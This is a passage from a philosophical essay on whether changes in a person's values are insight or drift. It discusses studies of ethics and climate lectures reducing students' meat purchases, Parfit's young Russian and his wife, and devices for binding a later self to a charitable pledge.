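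The researchers also obtained 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants for 495 of the students. Before the classes, 52 percent of the larger purchases in each group contained meat. Afterwards, the figure was 45 percent among students who had studied meat ethics and still 52 percent among the controls. The teaching changed what people said by about 14 percentage points and what they bought by about 7. The researchers found no effect when they tried to measure it with food vouchers, but few students redeemed them. In *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, the same three researchers report a similar result with new classes.

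The students who changed their minds about factory farming probably do not account for the whole fall in meat purchases. If the fall came only from the extra 14 percent of students whom the class had convinced, and they bought food as often as everybody else, they would have had to cut their meat purchases by 50 percentage points, from about 52 percent to about 2 percent, becoming nearly vegetarian almost immediately. Some of the fall probably came from students who already thought that factory farming was wrong and now began to act on it, or from students who ate less meat without ever agreeing that it was wrong. For the first group, the class would have corrected a lapse or revived a fading motive, without necessarily changing their values.

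Andrew Jalil, Joshua Tasoff and Arturo Vargas Bustamante tested a different kind of lecture at an American college. They randomly assigned students to hear either a 50-minute talk on how meat production contributes to climate change, with some information about health, or a talk on an unrelated subject. *Eating to save the planet* (2020) reports that the talk on meat reduced students' probability of buying a meal with meat by 4.6 percentage points. The researchers kept collecting data from the college's dining service, and *Low-cost climate-change informational intervention reduces meat consumption among students for 3 years* (2023), which covers over 100,000 meals, reports a reduction of 5.6 percentage points that showed no sign of wearing off in three years.

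That is remarkable for a single lecture, especially since the share of pledgers who record a gift falls by almost two fifths between the first year and the third. The comparison is a little unfair, because eating slightly less meat is a much smaller sacrifice than giving away a tenth of one's income, and the students could do it on any day they liked. Still, the effect outlasted the mood the students were in when they left the lecture. The experimenter also chose at random who heard the talk, so the effect can't be due to the kind of people who go to climate talks.

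However, the students may have learned new facts without changing their values. Someone who already cared about the climate could learn that beef causes far more emissions than beans and still have the same values. The philosophy classes come closer to testing whether reasons can change values, since an article against eating meat contains arguments about what we owe to animals. But the students in the first study could also watch a video, and they talked to other students and to a teacher who had assigned the reading. Schwitzgebel and his colleagues say they can't tell which part of the teaching made the difference.

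Even if the argument caused the change, the experiments would show only that arguments influence people. Realists would count the change as insight only if they thought the argument was good, and idealizing subjectivists only if they thought these students would have accepted it after long reflection. Someone who judges a change by its cause would want to know whether the students were responding to the argument's merits. Neither team gave a third group an equally well-written article with a bad argument, which would have tested this. If that article had changed as many lunch choices, the students would have been responding to the writing or the teacher instead of the reasoning.

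### What a better study would measure

To tell the five histories apart, a study would have to ask people repeatedly, from the time they make a commitment, what they think they ought to do, how much they want to do it, and what they actually do. If researchers had sent Ana these questions every six months from age 22, they could have looked for the following patterns.

| History | Belief that she ought to give a tenth | Wish to give | Other signs |
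|---|---|---|---|
| Moral insight | Falls before her giving does | May fall with the belief | Names a reason at the time, and would reconsider if someone refuted it |
| Value drift | Fades, often after her giving has fallen | Fades too | Follows a change of company or habit; her reasons come later |
| Lapse | Stays | Stays, but loses to other wishes | Giving returns with a standing order |
| Fading motivation | Stays | Falls, even when little competes with it | The wish may return after rest |
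| Changed circumstances | Stays, with exceptions she would always have allowed | Stays | Giving falls with an illness or a lost job and recovers afterwards |

Few real people would fit one row for the whole twelve years. The Ana who fell into arrears starts in the third row and ends in the second, and a researcher who saw her only at 22 and 34 would miss her time in the third. The questionnaires would also need to ask her to choose between values, because if she rated both strangers and family "very important" every time, the researcher would not see a change in which came first.

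Researchers can test some of the causes through random assignment. They can't randomly assign people to have children, but some universities randomly assign roommates, so researchers could compare students who wanted the same thing at 18 and were then placed with generous people or with big spenders. That would supply the control group that Ana's case lacks. In a second experiment, researchers could give people good and bad arguments for giving up a commitment, then test whether those who gave it up could tell the good arguments from the bad ones.

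The hardest part would be finding the people who leave. Researchers would have to collect several contacts for everyone at the start, pay people for answering, and perhaps ask a friend who knew them at 22. They would also have to wait, because the slow kind of drift may take ten years, although most pledgers who stop do so within two. Even with complete records, they could not fill in the first row by measurement alone, because an honest mistake about partiality would look the same in them as an insight.

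## How far an earlier self may bind a later one

At 22 Ana can't know which of the five histories she will live through, and twelve years later she may be unable to tell which one it was. Making the pledge hard to break risks holding her to a mistake, and leaving it easy to break risks losing a value worth keeping. Her family would bear the first error, losing 5,400 a year, while strangers would bear the second without ever knowing about it.

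A simple calculation shows what the choice depends on. Suppose Ana expects that she will one day want to give up the pledge. Let *q* be the probability that this change of mind would be insight and not drift. Let *L* be the loss if she has bound herself and the change was insight, and *M* the loss if she has stayed free and the change was drift. Binding herself is the better choice if

*qL* < (1 − *q*)*M*, which means *q* < *M* / (*L* + *M*).

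If the two errors are equally bad, Ana should bind herself when *q* is below one half. In the convenience test, the invented numbers give a *q* of 0.40 for a change that saves her money and convinces her, so she should. If being stuck with a mistake were twice as bad as losing a good value, the threshold would fall to one third, and she should stay free. But the calculation relies on Ana's judgment at 22 of how bad each error is, and her later self may disagree.

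### Values he expects to hold

Thomas Nagel describes someone who now values sex, spontaneity, frequent risks and strong emotions, but believes that in twenty years he will value security, status, wealth and tranquillity. Nagel thinks two responses are possible, which Parfit (1984) quotes in *Reasons and Persons*. The person may be so sure that his future values are worthless that he gives them no weight now. Or he may treat both sets of values as preferences, under a principle such as living in whatever style one chooses, in which case he should keep the option of a respectable life open.

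One familiar theory of prudence, on which people should give equal weight to all their present and future desires, requires the second response. Parfit points out that, on this theory, a young radical should not sign a petition that might seriously embarrass his conservative middle-aged self unless he has enough to gain. He may give conservative values less weight because he might not become conservative, but not because he finds them contemptible. Parfit thinks this is clearly irrational for anyone who believes that values can be better or worse justified, since the man would have to give what he considers worthless the same weight as what he considers right.

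That seems correct about status, but not everything on Nagel's list is like status. Valuing tranquillity may be little more than liking quiet evenings, and a man who expects to like them has an ordinary reason to save some money.

A person's future values might also deserve weight because he expects to grow wiser. Parfit replies that if he can predict a particular change of mind and already thinks it would be an improvement, he has in effect changed his mind. But people often expect to grow wiser without knowing what they will conclude. A woman of 22 may be confident that she will understand families better at 34. She can't adopt her later view now because she doesn't know what it is, but she has some reason to leave herself room to act on it.

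Ana may equally expect to get worse rather than better. Parfit remarks that people commonly lose their ideals, and that many poets choose worse and worse poems for successive editions of their selected work. He thinks neither expectation is more justified in general. One reason to give every self an equal say, as Pettigrew's average would with equal weights, is that it seems arrogant to assume that one happens to be right at the moment. Parfit points out that this reason also applies to other people. If Ana distrusts her view because it is only what she thinks now, she should also give weight to everyone else who is as likely to be right.

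The older self can use the same reasoning. Parfit thinks people can rationally ignore a desire they lost by changing their minds, unless they regard the change as a corruption. An old desire may carry no weight even when the person's values haven't changed. From age 7 to 24, Parfit wanted above all to be a poet, regardless of what he might want later. He never decided that poetry mattered less, yet he thinks most of us would find it hard to believe that he still had a strong reason to write poems.

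At both 22 and 34, Ana has reason to act on the view she holds at the time. If at 34 she no longer thinks she should give a tenth, having once wanted to doesn't give her a reason to continue, though having promised to might.

### The Russian's wife

The best-known example of such a promise comes from *Later selves and moral principles* (Parfit, 1973). A young Russian in the nineteenth century will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a legal document that will give the land away automatically, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent. Then he asks her to promise to refuse. If he loses his ideals, he says, she should think that he has ceased to exist and that the man asking is only his later self. In middle age he asks for her consent and says that he releases her from the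 promise.

The person who received a promise can usually waive it, whatever its wording. Parfit compares this to a general who orders an attack at dawn and tells his troops to disregard any later order to the contrary. If he later orders a retreat, they should retreat. Someone who has promised never to give a friend cigarettes may refuse when the friend begs for one, but that is because addiction clouds the friend's judgement, whereas the Russian may be perfectly clear-headed.

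His wife may still feel bound, and Parfit's view of personal identity explains why. Parfit holds that a person's survival consists largely in connections of memory, character and intention, which can be stronger or weaker. He compares people with nations, because it can be unclear whether a nation survived an event like the Norman Conquest. When the connections have weakened greatly, we can speak of an earlier and a later self. The wife made her promise to the young man. If he is gone, nobody can release her from it, just as nobody could release her from a promise to help a friend's children after the friend had died. She also loved the young man and would feel that breaking the promise betrayed him.

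In Parfit's 1984 retelling of the story, the young man calls his future self a "corrupted later self", but the argument doesn't depend on corruption. Suppose a young landowner despises peasants and makes his wife promise never to let him give them land. By 45 he sees them as his equals and wants to give them the land. He has changed as much as the socialist did, so by the same reasoning his wife must refuse. Most of us would want her to agree. We may therefore side with the socialist's wife mainly because we approve of giving the land away.

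Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, objects that Parfit applies the idea of successive selves only where it helps the young man. If a promise can bind only the self who makes it, the young Russian has no right to commit an inheritance that will go to a later self. The wife has had about twenty years to change, so her promise may bind her less. The husband has lost his socialism but kept some of his memories, character traits and projects, so he may still have some power to release her from it. Beck adds that if the young man is as good as dead, she is his widow, whereas the document gives a say only to his wife.

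The inheritance is a serious problem, while the widow is only a debating point. Parfit himself compares future selves to future generations, who have no vote and whose interests need protection, and he thinks that if it is wrong to treat somebody else in a certain way, it is also wrong to treat one's own later self that way. If the young man treats the middle-aged landowner as somebody else, he can't easily justify disposing of the landowner's property.

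Korsgaard's *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency* gives a reason not to treat the heir as somebody else. She argues that people have practical grounds for regarding themselves as one agent over time, whatever the metaphysics of identity. A person has only one body to act with, and careers, friendships and most other things that matter to her take years. The young Russian's plan also takes years. He intends to give away land he doesn't yet have, and it is hard to see how he could intend that without thinking of the heir as himself.

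If Korsgaard is right, Ana at 34 can't dismiss the pledge as something another woman said. But a single agent can change her mind. Korsgaard compares a person to a state, whose citizens become one agent by adopting a way of settling conflicts and making decisions. States generally keep treaties that earlier governments signed. They can also amend their constitutions, often by a slower procedure than for ordinary laws.

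A promise to other people raises fewer puzzles. If the Russian had promised the land to the peasants, only they could have released him from it. If a clinic hired a nurse because Ana had promised it money, the clinic could complain when she stopped paying, and its complaint would not depend on her younger self's wishes. But Parfit thinks it plausible that a commitment weakens as the connections to the person who made it weaken. He admits that people could use this idea insincerely, like a robber who blames his past self for robbing a bank that morning.

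### Locking oneself in

Effective altruists who worry about drift recommend several ways of binding a later self. One is a donor-advised fund, which lets a person put money aside for charity now and recommend later which charities receive it. She can't take the money back to spend on herself. This suits someone who thinks that her later self may stop wanting to give but will still choose charities sensibly. Beck's objection hardly applies here, because she is giving up money she already has. It applies more to Ana's pledge, because at 22 she was promising money from a salary she had not yet earned.

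A public pledge to give relies on the later self's wish to look good to the people who heard it. That wish may keep her giving through a year when she would otherwise have stopped out of carelessness. It may also keep her giving for a decade after she has concluded, for good reasons, that she shouldn't, or lead her to hide that she has stopped. One advocate of public commitment also asks people not to shame those who drift, which is humane but removes some of the pressure to keep the pledge.

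Choosing friends or a city for their values influences what a person wants. If Ana had lived among people who gave a tenth, giving that much might never have begun to seem odd to her. But their company has no more bearing on whether her values are right than her colleagues' kitchens did. She could answer that everyone's friends influence them, and that she would rather have friends who push her towards what she now thinks is right. That is reasonable, but if she chooses friends this way, the fact that she still holds her conviction is not much evidence that it is right.

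A person can also bind her later self by choosing a career that is hard to leave. One piece of advice is to study development economics instead of general economics, or to build a reputation at charities instead of firms, so that fewer well-paid alternatives are open later. This assumes that her value is right and that the same work will keep serving it. If a health programme turns out to do nothing, a donor can quickly redirect her money, but someone who has spent ten years learning to run the programme will find it harder to change course.

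The evidence for these devices is thin, and the person who compiled the longest list of them says it rests largely on intuition. By one count, about three quarters of the 17 people who started the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's main organisations, in 2011 were still highly dedicated six and a half years later. In Savoie's count, fewer than half had kept to their old level after five years. One of the founders said making a few very altruistic friends had made a huge difference. But people who help to start an organisation probably already care more than most, so the comparison can't show that friends or jobs kept them dedicated.

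A former charity worker who retrained as a nurse practitioner describes the opposite experience. Among classmates who mostly wanted a comfortable life, they avoided talking about how little difference an extra clinician makes and began to consider spending more on appearances. This is only one story, but it shows how new peers could change a person's values.

### Forty and twenty

A critic of such commitments asked whether anyone at 20 would want to be constrained by what they thought at 12, and suggested that people at 40 will feel the same about themselves at 20. Someone who wanted to commit answered that they expected to keep believing they should help others, but to feel a growing pull to spend money on themselves and the people around them. They wanted a commitment to keep them doing what they had thought right all along.

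This is a good reply to the critic when the older person still agrees with the younger one, as in a lapse or fading motivation. For example, a standing order that pays the charity before a boiler repair can use up the money doesn't impose one self's values on another. The reply doesn't work if the older person has changed her mind.

The comparison with a child is unfair, however. A 12-year-old lacks abilities that nearly everyone has by 20, whereas the changes between 20 and 40 don't all make people better judges. People learn a good deal about work, illness and children, but they also acquire more to protect and may lose their sensitivity to something, as Parfit's poets did. At 34, Ana knows what it is like to have a daughter, but she also stands to keep the money. At 22, she knew less about what she was promising but had less to gain from the answer. It seems sensible to let the older Ana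 decide, but to make her take some time and explain her reasons.

### Slowing the change down

Ana could do this at 22 by writing down why she is pledging and what kinds of reason she would accept for stopping. One effective altruist recommends such letters to keep a later self from rationalising drift. If Ana came to accept partiality through her reading, she could point to the step she had missed when she wrote the letter. If she had drifted, she would find an argument that she had stopped thinking about but never refuted. That wouldn't prove her wrong, but she would see that she had changed, unlike the students who misremembered their opinions on busing. If she had written that a sick child would come first, the letter would also show that paying for her daughter's treatment was not a change of values.

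The letter would do little for the procrastinator, who already agrees with it, and the exhausted donor might take it as another appeal. It also wouldn't reliably catch drift. Participants in the Swedish choice-blindness experiment defended views they had just rejected, so if Ana had drifted, she might write a fluent reply and believe it.

Someone else should therefore read the reply. Ana could give her old friend the right to hear about any cut in advance and object to it, though not the veto that the Russian gave his wife. If she has drifted, he could ask when she last thought about the sick child next door. If she is procrastinating, he could ask whether she has set up the transfer. If she is exhausted, he might notice that she needs rest more than an argument. But he isn't neutral, since he admired her at 22, and people tend to see the true self in changes they approve of. He may also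 have changed, like the wife in Beck's version. A second witness who never liked the pledge would help. Agreement between the two that she had found a real gap in her old argument would be better evidence than either opinion alone.

She could also decide that any cut takes effect only after a year. Holton would advise a tempted person not to reconsider at all. A waiting period lets her reconsider as often as she likes but stops her from acting on the result while the temptation lasts. It would keep her from acting on an excuse she makes in the month the boiler breaks, or on a change of heart that reverses once life settles down. It probably wouldn't stop a nine-year drift, because her view would be the same after another year of the same lunches. Her daughter's treatment couldn't wait, so she would need an exception for emergencies. The exception would need an end date, or the family would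 go on to spend the money on the car. If she has learned something, the delay costs her 5,400, whereas an unbreakable pledge would cost her 162,000 over thirty more years at the same income.

Finally, she could require stronger grounds for changes in her own favour, as the convenience test suggests. One way to apply this is to imagine someone else using the same argument to reach a conclusion that would hurt her. Suppose a rich stranger could easily pay for her daughter's treatment but buys a second boat, saying that family comes first. If Ana thinks he owes her daughter something, then partiality alone doesn't justify giving only a hundredth. This case would trouble the Ana who drifted and the Ana who uses family as an excuse for a lapse. The Ana who read about partiality would have to work out how much it permits, which she may not have done. The rule should be weaker for people under a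 heavy burden, like the woman with the violent husband, who should not have to wait a year or convince a friend before she leaves.

There is also no direct evidence that these slower measures work. The closest result may be the one about Giving What We Can's Trial Pledge, but it concerns waiting before making a commitment and is little evidence about waiting before leaving one.

The young Russian could have used the same measures. He could have asked his wife to refuse his older self for one year, show him his earlier reasons, and consent only if he could answer them. If the older man had discovered something the younger one had missed, he would have lost only a year. But a patient, well-spoken cynic would probably get his estates back too, and the peasants would lose the land because the young man had left his older self free to reconsider.
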